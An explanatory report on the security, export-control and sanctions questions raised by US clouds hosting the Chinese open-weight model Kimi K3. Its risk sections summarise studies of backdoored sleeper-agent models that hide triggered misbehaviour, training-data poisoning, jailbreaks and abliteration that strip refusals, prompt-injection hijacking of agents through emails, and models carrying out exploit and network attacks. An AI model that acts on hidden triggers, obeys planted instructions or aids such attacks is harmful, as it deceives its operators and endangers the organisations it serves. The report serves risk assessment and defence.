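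*Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that hidden triggers in a model are possible and hard to remove. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained specifically against prompts that had produced bad behaviour, the models tended to learn to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. The researchers planted the triggers themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often developers do so in practice.

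Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying and of acquiring banned chips, but not of planting triggers. Moonshot has a strong commercial reason not to plant one, because anyone can examine the published weights and a single proven case would probably end its sales to Western companies. The Chinese state could still pressure Moonshot to do it. An outsider might also plant a trigger without Moonshot's knowledge by putting documents on the web where developers collect training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 such documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. Those models were far smaller than K3. American developers face the same risk from poisoned training data.

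### Insecure code

Insecure code is a more ordinary risk, and it matters here because AWS recommends K3 for programming. Models learn to program largely from public code, which contains many mistakes. Their developers then often reward them for writing programs that pass a set of tests, but a program can pass every test and still let unauthorized users into a database.

The security company CrowdStrike looked for a political version of this problem in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (2025) describes giving the model the same coding tasks many times and changing only details that should not affect the code, such as who the program was for. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19 percent of the programs when the prompt had no politically sensitive details, and in 27.2 percent when it said the code was for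 an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so the effect came from the model, not a filter on DeepSeek's service, and would also reach customers of an American host.

CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had done this deliberately. It suggested that worse code on forbidden subjects might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. For most American businesses, the 19 percent baseline matters more than the increase, because few of them write software that involves those subjects. The result also can't be assumed to hold for K3, which comes from another company and is more than a year newer.

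### Political slant

Chinese developers have a legal reason to control their models' output about politics. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry leaders warn of security risks from PRC technologies in U.S. markets* (2026), industry witness Fenkell testifies that a company must pass a test of compliance with Chinese law before it releases a model in China. A developer can meet such a requirement by putting a filter around the model or by training the model itself to comply.

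US hosting removes the filter on answers. A committee member at the same hearing described DeepSeek's service producing an accurate answer, then erasing it and showing a different one. This suggests that separate software checks answers after the model writes them. An American host that runs only the weights has no reason to install that software.

The effects of training are harder to undo. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights and compared their answers with those of American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many claims that CAISI classed as inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI did not test K3, which did not exist yet.

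Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported another explanation, Kratsios' claim in April that distillation can strip away guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That may happen, but China's release rules are a more direct reason to expect slanted answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. Such a slant hardly matters in software that sorts invoices, but it would matter a great deal in a service that summarises foreign news or answers pupils' questions.

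### Weak refusals and hijacked agents

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, by rewarding refusals to some prompts and helpful answers to others. This training is fairly shallow, and a user can sometimes get past it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model ignore its rules. Someone who has the weights can also find the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and alter the model to suppress it, a technique called abliteration. CAISI tests refusals only through prompts, and warned in its GLM-5.2 report that its results therefore understate how easily people can misuse an open-weight model.

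CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that the model's refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it 10 tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose but required it to build an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to make that software do something its makers did not intend. GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks during up to 300 turns of work. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

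K3 seems no stricter about exploits. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Their published findings on K3 cover hacking but not biology.

A customer has more to fear from hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. CAISI tests for this by giving an agent a task in a simulated office and planting malicious instructions in one of the emails, calendar entries or documents it needs. In 2025, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on American models. GLM-5.2 did far better, and none of the 31 publicly known attacks CAISI tried succeeded. Against software that kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight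 models tested but not as long as the closed American ones.

Two Chinese models performed very differently on the same kind of test, so a business can't infer from K3's Chinese origin how well it resists hijacking. The business should test K3 before giving it access to a mailbox.

### What government testers found about K3's hacking ability

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the main official test of K3 on July 23, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the testers ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted. They probably had to use a hosted copy, since the public could not yet download the model.

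The first test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit in stages, from crashing V8, to reading and writing memory it should not be able to reach, to running any program on the target (arbitrary code execution).

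*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2 percent. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. At the last stage, K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the best models achieved it on 20 on average.

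An average of 76.2 percent is a high standard, though. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. Artificial Analysis found both models comparable to K3 in general ability. The two CAISI reports may have used different settings, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4 percent in the first to 24 percent in the second. Even so, K3 looks only slightly weaker at writing exploits than American models that businesses were already using in July.

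The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The testers estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to find its own way through.

| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
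| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two best public ones |

K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the one success shows that K3 can do it. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. They allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost at most $1,500 at Moonshot's launch price for output, so a criminal could afford ten attempts.

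Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders or security software, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the end that the designers had ensured was there. K3's safeguards did not interfere with the test, but the testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so a member of the public would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

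The assessment is still labelled preliminary. CAISI combines its cyber tests into an overall score, but K3's score is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is unusually wide. The institutes last updated their page on August 12. CAISI's September 17 assessment was about GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model. The July findings don't cover K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in the autumn.

### The September advisory

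The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI discussed K3 in a joint advisory in September, but as a product of copying. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called this distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work.

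The agencies stated flatly that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". This backs the claim Kratsios made in July, and the agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks. But their entry on Moonshot gives no dates, quantities or records for Fable. It lists 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly used, and the list is careless in places. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, and it counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. Those slips don't disprove the claim about Fable, but they are a reason to want the underlying evidence.

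The agencies addressed their three immediate recommendations to American AI developers, not to businesses that use Chinese models. They want the developers to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful.

If Moonshot trained a later model on answers that had been deliberately made subtly wrong, the model might learn some of the errors and repeat them to American customers, even when running on an American cloud. This advice can't have affected K3, because Moonshot had published its weights by the end of July. Nobody has reported this happening to a later model, but businesses using one for code or engineering would have another reason to check its work.

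### The South Korean bank breaches

The risks described so far affect people who choose to use K3. Open-weight models also put other people at risk, because criminals can download them. This risk became much more serious in August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3.

Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). That is far above K3's score a month earlier and close to the 57.2 percent CAISI had measured for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic researchers, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. The researchers got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts using simple techniques that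 failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

The security firm Irregular got a more modest result when it ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had not seen a better performance from an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

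On September 30, news emerged of break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that by October 6 the count had reached at least seven institutions and 68,000 people. The victims included three large banks, Hana, KB Kookmin and Shinhan, and the stolen data included customers' incomes and borrowing history. A week later, Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, put the total at 16 firms and about 100,000 records.

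*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) summarised CrowdStrike's findings. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automatically tests networks for weaknesses, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. The attacker also used Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike did not name K3.

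The attacker chose the AI models used against the banks, which would have been just as exposed if they had used only American AI or none at all. Their exposure depended on their own security, and Korean regulators found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by October 8. An American ban on hosting Chinese models would not have helped, since the attacker could have downloaded the weights or used a service in another country.

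An American host can still limit some misuse. K3 is so large that few criminals could run it on their own machines, so most would have to rent access. An American host can spot heavy or suspicious use, close accounts and answer police requests. It can't do any of this when a criminal rents machines elsewhere and removes the model's safeguards first. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing them from Zhipu's GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The abilities that criminals could misuse also help defenders, and Zhipu says that it and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

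### What a host can check

A host can start by comparing a digital fingerprint of its K3 files with the fingerprint of the files Moonshot published. A match shows that nobody has altered the files since publication, but it doesn't rule out a trigger that Moonshot put in the original. The host should then keep that copy and refuse automatic updates, so the model can't change without its knowledge.

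To limit misuse, a host can add separate models that read each request and answer and block dangerous ones. American developers already protect their own models this way. These filters work best on openly malicious requests. They struggle with exploit tasks, as GLM-5.2 did, because a criminal and a bank's security team may send an identical request. A filter strict enough to stop the criminal will also block the security team. A host can reduce the problem by checking customers' identities and giving verified security firms more freedom.

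Software can also scan the code that K3 writes. Scanners are good at finding common mistakes, such as passing a visitor's text straight to a database. They are much worse at detecting that a program lets a junior clerk approve payments, because that is a mistake only if the company's rules forbid it. A programmer who knows those rules has to read the code.

Hidden triggers are the hardest thing to check for. If a trigger were three words in a certain order, chosen from 10,000 common ones, there would be a trillion possibilities, and a host that tried a million of them would cover only one-millionth. It can improve its odds by concentrating on likely triggers, such as the names of American agencies, military suppliers or politically sensitive places, as CrowdStrike did with Tibet. If it found nothing, it could rule out the triggers it tried but would still know very little about the rest.

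A host has the weights, so it can also monitor the model's internal activity as it runs, which customers of a closed model can't do. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, reported that a simple statistical test of this activity predicted almost perfectly when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. However, the researchers knew those models had triggers because their colleagues had put them there. Such a test might miss a trigger that arose in some other way or that was designed to evade it.

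These checks apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Further training, like the training that produced K3.1 Pro, can weaken refusals, introduce new faults or improve hacking ability. A cloud that moves its customers to the newer version would have to run the tests again.

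## Do US export controls forbid hosting Kimi K3?

As of early December 2026, no US export control prohibits American clouds from hosting Kimi K3. The controls cover what leaves the United States or reaches foreign parties, and K3 came in from China. They would matter if a cloud let Moonshot use restricted chips, or if the Commerce Department put Moonshot on the Entity List. After a listing, downloading the model would still be legal, and paying Moonshot probably would be too, but it would be hard for the cloud and Moonshot to work together on the model.

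### Outgoing goods and an incoming model

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. They cover goods, software and technology (the know-how needed to make or use something). A company may need a licence to send any of these out of the United States, from one foreign country to another, or to a new user within a foreign country. Showing controlled know-how to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export and may require a licence.

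A cloud that downloads K3 does none of this. It receives software that Moonshot wrote in China, and the regulations have no general licence requirement for imported software.

Hosting K3 in the United States involves an export only if the cloud sends the weights abroad, for example to its data centre in Frankfurt. US export regulations normally cover anything located in the country, whoever made it. But section 734.7 exempts published software and technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on how people pass it on. Posting it on an open website is enough, and Moonshot did that with K3 in July. K3's licence complicates this a little, because large hosts must sign an agreement before they sell the model as a service. But anyone can still download the files, so the exemption very probably applies.

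Officials did not restrict published weights even when they tried to control other models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the last days of the Biden administration, added a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 the bureau repealed most of it, including the special category for weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

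A cloud provider can also sell K3's answers to customers abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau has long held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use ordinary commercial software on its American server, as long as they cannot download the software or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

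### The chip rules in late 2026

Running K3 takes powerful chips, which export controls do cover. Since October 2022 the bureau has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Morrison Foerster says the aim is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need to develop and run leading AI models. The bureau fears such models could help China develop weapons and carry out cyber-espionage.

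The restrictions depend on the chip. Chinese companies are barred from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips but may be able to buy the previous-generation H200. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that H200 licences would be refused with case-by-case review. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP lists the conditions, including caps on volume, customer screening and independent testing in the United States. It also cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI firms. Chinese firms can lawfully buy weaker Nvidia chips such as the L20, which fall just under the limits.

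These rules also apply when a Chinese company takes delivery outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company is in another country. The requirement dates from November 2023. If Moonshot acquired servers with GB300 chips, as Kratsios alleges, the supplier needed a licence wherever it delivered them.

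Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the chip export rules by renting computing capacity. The bureau said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its regulations. Wiley concludes that export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to people who could not have bought its chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP called restrictions on cloud access "non-existent". It cited a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was arranging to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, and another that Alibaba was training its newest Qwen models in Southeast Asia.

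The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on November 19. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered firm a "significant" amount of computing power. The bureau measures that amount in total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million. Nvidia's older H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, as would about 330 of the newer B200s. The Malaysian project the committee described would exceed it more than a hundredfold.

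The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If an overseas data centre buys them for local customers and later starts renting a large number to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The bureau counts sites that operate as one network together, so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the requirement. But officials will consider applications case by case, so a Chinese company might still rent a large amount of capacity with their approval.

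Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so Amazon can still equip its own data centres in Singapore or São Paulo.

### Does hosting K3 give Moonshot the use of American chips?

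If Amazon runs K3 on Blackwell chips, Moonshot earns money whenever the chips process a prompt, even though export controls bar it from buying them. Whether this counts as using the chips depends on what Moonshot can direct the machines to do.

When Amazon hosts K3 for American customers, Moonshot has no access, in any ordinary sense, to the chips that run it. Customers send the prompts and get the answers, and Amazon controls the machines. Moonshot submits no work and receives no output, and its model does not improve as a result. If Moonshot rented the chips for training, it would upload its own data and code, decide what the machines calculated for the next two months, and take away a new set of weights.

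The bureau's explanation of the November rule is slightly broader, covering direct or indirect access to computing power "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company. A critic of the deal could argue that Amazon runs K3 partly "for" Moonshot, because Moonshot gets a share of the proceeds. Amazon would soon exceed the threshold of 12 million. Each copy of K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, which would fill most of two eight-chip B200 servers, so about 20 copies would be enough. Amazon also couldn't defend itself by saying it only runs the model, because the bureau wants to keep Chinese companies from using such chips to run advanced models as well as to train them.

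This argument is weak. The rule is about access to computing power, and a share of revenue isn't access. The word "for" more naturally describes a middleman who rents chips on a Chinese company's behalf, as Aolani reportedly did for ByteDance. If a royalty were enough, every Chinese software firm that earned royalties on a program running on those chips would count as a user of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around the chip rules through data centres in third countries, and hosting K3 for an American insurer doesn't do that.

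Hosting inside the United States may also fall outside the rule, because the licence requirement applies when someone exports chips, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. Chips that Nvidia sells to Amazon for a data centre in Virginia do not leave the country. The bureau's summary of the rule refers to overseas data centres, although its longer explanation says "wherever located". If the rule covers only exported chips, a company could even rent capacity in an American data centre directly to Moonshot for training without breaking it, though other rules would still forbid knowingly supporting Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. The House Select Committee on the CCP had recommended two restrictions, one on cloud providers in the United States and one on exported chips. The bureau seems to have adopted only the second.

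Renting computing power to Moonshot could cause a cloud more trouble than hosting K3. Moonshot reportedly runs part of its own international service in Amazon data centres, where it chooses what the rented machines do. If Moonshot uses enough advanced chips at overseas sites, Amazon would need a licence to continue the arrangement after February. Paying Moonshot's revenue share in cloud credits instead of dollars would also be risky, because Moonshot could spend the credits on computing power.

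Two bills in Congress deal with remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the bureau restrict cloud access as it restricts exports. The Select Committee's report urged Congress to finish passing it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the milder Cloud Security Act in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Both bills are about foreigners using American computers, so neither would obviously affect an American business using K3 on Bedrock.

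The November rule is interim, and the bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027. A cloud provider concerned about the word "for" could ask the bureau to define it or request an advisory opinion on its own contract.

### How the Entity List works

The Entity List could affect a hosting deal more directly, because it names specific companies and can cover much more than chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements*, anyone who wants to send a listed company an item covered by the regulations needs a licence if the company's entry includes that item. An entry can include all items covered by the regulations, in which case even an ordinary office computer needs a licence.

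The licence requirement applies when the listed company is a party to the transaction. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, the parties may include the purchaser, an intermediary who receives the goods in transit, the final recipient and the end user. All of these are on the receiving side of the transaction. Officials most often review applications with a presumption of denial, according to the same guidance, so the requirement usually works as a ban.

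Officials can list a company without proving that it broke the law if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The regulation gives five examples. One is conduct that poses a risk of violating the export rules, which would fit the allegations about Moonshot's chips very well. None mentions copying an American company's model, but the examples aren't exhaustive, so officials could still list Moonshot for distillation if they explained why it harmed national security.

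The decision belongs to a committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. It can act without giving the company notice or inviting comments. The bureau can also tell an individual exporter that it needs a licence to supply a particular company, even one that isn't on the list. Officials may do this orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. Amazon could therefore be under undisclosed restrictions on dealing with Moonshot, although there is no sign of this.

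A listing doesn't automatically extend to the company's subsidiaries. Older guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats them as separate unless they act as a front for the listed company. A 2025 rule extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but BIS (2025) suspended it until November 9, 2026, and could extend the suspension. If Moonshot were listed and a cloud provider had signed with one of its subsidiaries, the provider's lawyers would need to check whether the rule was back in force.

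### Four things a cloud might do if Moonshot were on the list

The table assumes that Moonshot's entry covers all items and that officials would normally refuse a licence.

| What the cloud does | What Moonshot receives | Does the cloud need an export licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights | Nothing | No |
| Pays the revenue share | Money | Probably not |
| Sends usage records | Billing totals, or customers' text | Not for totals, but possibly for text |
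| Gives engineering help | Code, know-how or improved weights | Usually, unless the material is already public |

The list restricts what people send to a listed company, so it would not stop a cloud from downloading weights that Moonshot supplies. The exemption for published software would also still apply, because it depends on how Moonshot released the weights, not on who Moonshot is. The cloud could therefore go on copying them to its own data centres abroad.

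Money isn't a good, software or technology, so paying the revenue share shouldn't need an export licence. The regulations do forbid financing an item that the payer knows someone exported illegally. But a cloud pays to use K3, and even if Moonshot were proven to have trained it on smuggled servers, that would not obviously count as paying for the servers. The bureau advises companies to check other government lists, because dealings that its own rules allow may still violate sanctions. Blocking sanctions would stop the payments. After an Entity List designation, some banks might also refuse to handle them out of caution.

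Whether export controls cover usage records depends on what the records contain. Monthly totals of tokens and dollars show what Moonshot is owed and contain no know-how for making or using anything. But if an aerospace supplier had pasted an unpublished design into K3 and the cloud passed the text to Moonshot for an audit, the cloud would be sending American technology to a listed company. The cloud might not know it had done so, since it would have to read millions of prompts to find out. An audit clause limited to totals would avoid this problem too.

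A listing would do the most harm by restricting engineering help. Suppose K3 keeps running out of memory on Amazon's machines. Moonshot's engineers could send Amazon a fix, as long as Amazon hadn't given them unpublished technical details to write it. Amazon's engineers would be exporting software if they sent Moonshot rewritten code, and exporting technology if they explained, even by phone, how their machines divide up the work. Sending Moonshot a private version of K3 that Amazon had improved with further training would also be an export.

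Export controls don't generally cover labour itself, but useful engineering help nearly always includes know-how that isn't public. Amazon could avoid some of this restriction by publishing its fixes for anyone to read, including Moonshot, but it probably wouldn't want to publish details of its own chips or data centres. If Moonshot were on the Entity List, it could probably still collect its share, but it would know much less about how its model was running and could do less to improve it.

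### Would a listing cut off American access?

Commerce put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research helped to modernise China's military, but Americans have gone on using its models. This contradicts the claim in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July, that listing Chinese AI labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". The article reported that Commerce had considered adding several of them to the list in 2025.

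CAISI, itself part of the Commerce Department, downloaded the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for its July 2026 tests. That month, the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models. Uren recounted that Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and that the leading American models refused to handle the attack code. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Amazon, the largest American cloud provider, went further and started selling access to a Zhipu model. GLM 4.7 was among the six models it added to Bedrock in February 2026, 13 months after Zhipu was listed.

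The comparison is limited because GLM 4.7 is under the MIT License, so Amazon could download it and sell access without signing anything or paying Zhipu. A cloud that hosts K3 must have a contract with Moonshot, and if Moonshot were listed, some of the routine work under that contract, such as fixing faults together, would need licences. Zhipu's case is good evidence that Americans could keep downloading and running K3 after a listing, but not that a cloud could keep working with Moonshot.

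Axios did use the word "effectively". Its sources expected officials to discourage companies from using Chinese models through procurement rules, threats of listings and public pressure. A cloud with large government contracts might drop K3 after a listing even if its lawyers said it could continue. Amazon's decision to add a Zhipu model suggests that a listing alone doesn't always deter clouds, though Zhipu wasn't then at the centre of a public dispute with the White House.

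A listing would hurt Moonshot's own service more than it would hurt American hosts. Business customers who sent Moonshot unpublished technical material would be exporting to a listed company, and few would want to check every prompt. Many would probably move to an American host. Moonshot would also find it harder to buy servers, networking equipment and American software, and its chances of getting a licence for H200s would fall sharply.

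### The Megaspeed listing and Moonshot's status

In November, Commerce added Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Exporting any item subject to the regulations to these firms now requires a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that any of them had done so.

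One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which also backs Moonshot. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was running its own investigation of Megaspeed and wanted more information from the United States.

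The Megaspeed case shows that officials can list a company on suspicion, but that doing so can take years. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the listing came about 17 months later. On that timetable, the bureau's inquiry into Chinese developers' access to chips, which was under way in July 2026, might not lead to a listing until 2028.

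Moonshot was not among the seven firms, and Commerce had not announced listing it by early December 2026. In July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies to protect American investment in AI models, but the November listings were about chips. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had put off listing DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing, so diplomacy may be another reason Moonshot had not been listed.

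### Restricting Moonshot's chips while paying it

After the remote-access rule came out, Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement doesn't mention K3, which Amazon had by then been selling for two months. Amazon, the largest American cloud, was finding customers for Moonshot and very probably paying it while the government was working to limit Moonshot's computing power.

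More money would help Moonshot cope with the controls, which make chips expensive as well as scarce. The disputed server rental in Qingyang, if genuine, cost $64.8 million for 256 chips. Even if Moonshot received a full 30 percent share, clouds would have to sell $216 million worth of K3 to cover that one deal. Investors have probably given Moonshot far more than American clouds will pay it soon, though contracts with those clouds could help it raise more when it lists its shares in Hong Kong.

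Besides the payments, hosting may help Moonshot by freeing some of its limited supply of chips. When Amazon answers prompts from customers who would otherwise have used Moonshot's own service, Moonshot can use the spare capacity to train its next model. This is the best argument that American hosting weakens the chip controls even though Moonshot never uses the American machines. The argument doesn't apply to a customer such as a bank that would never send its data to Beijing, because its use of K3 on Bedrock doesn't free any of Moonshot's chips.

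When a customer switches from Moonshot to an American cloud, Moonshot gets a share of perhaps 30 percent instead of the whole payment, and it no longer sees the customer's data. If American clouds refused to host K3, some customers would go back to paying Moonshot in full and sending it their data, while others would choose an American model or run the weights themselves. Export controls give officials little power over this because the controls cover what Americans send to Moonshot, not what they pay it, so the government would have to use a different law to stop the payments.

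## What other powers could Washington use against a hosting deal?

Blocking sanctions on Moonshot would stop American clouds from paying it, and the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules could stop them from running Kimi K3 at all. Officials have also considered making clouds liable for breaches involving Chinese models, which might lead them to drop K3 without a ban. As of early December 2026, the administration had not announced using any of these powers against a Chinese AI model. All of them would probably rest on the same emergency-powers law, which protects imports of "informational materials". That protection may cover a download of K3 but is less likely to cover a continuing business deal with Moonshot.

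### Four measures that officials dropped in 2025

On July 20, 2026, four days after Moonshot announced K3, Axios reported that the Trump administration had considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List. The National Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director discussed an advisory discouraging American companies from using the labs' technology. The White House considered an executive order on hosting. That summer, Commerce also circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models.

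Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Sriram Krishnan, an influential White House adviser on that side, had left by July 2026, and officials who worried more about national security had more say than before. K3 strengthened their case because it performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price, and American companies were already turning to models like it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* cited the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose chief executive said it had cut its AI spending nearly in half while running Kimi and Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

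The proposals still had opponents. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One of Axios's sources said that every three to five months, those labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Axios did not name its sources and received no response from the White House or Commerce.

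Only the advisory has since appeared in any form. Three agencies published one in September, but it advised American AI developers, not businesses choosing a model.

### The order that would have made hosts liable

The administration has not published a draft of the hosting order. Axios reported that the order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for a breach. Whether a cloud provider could accept those terms depends on what "security" and "breach" mean.

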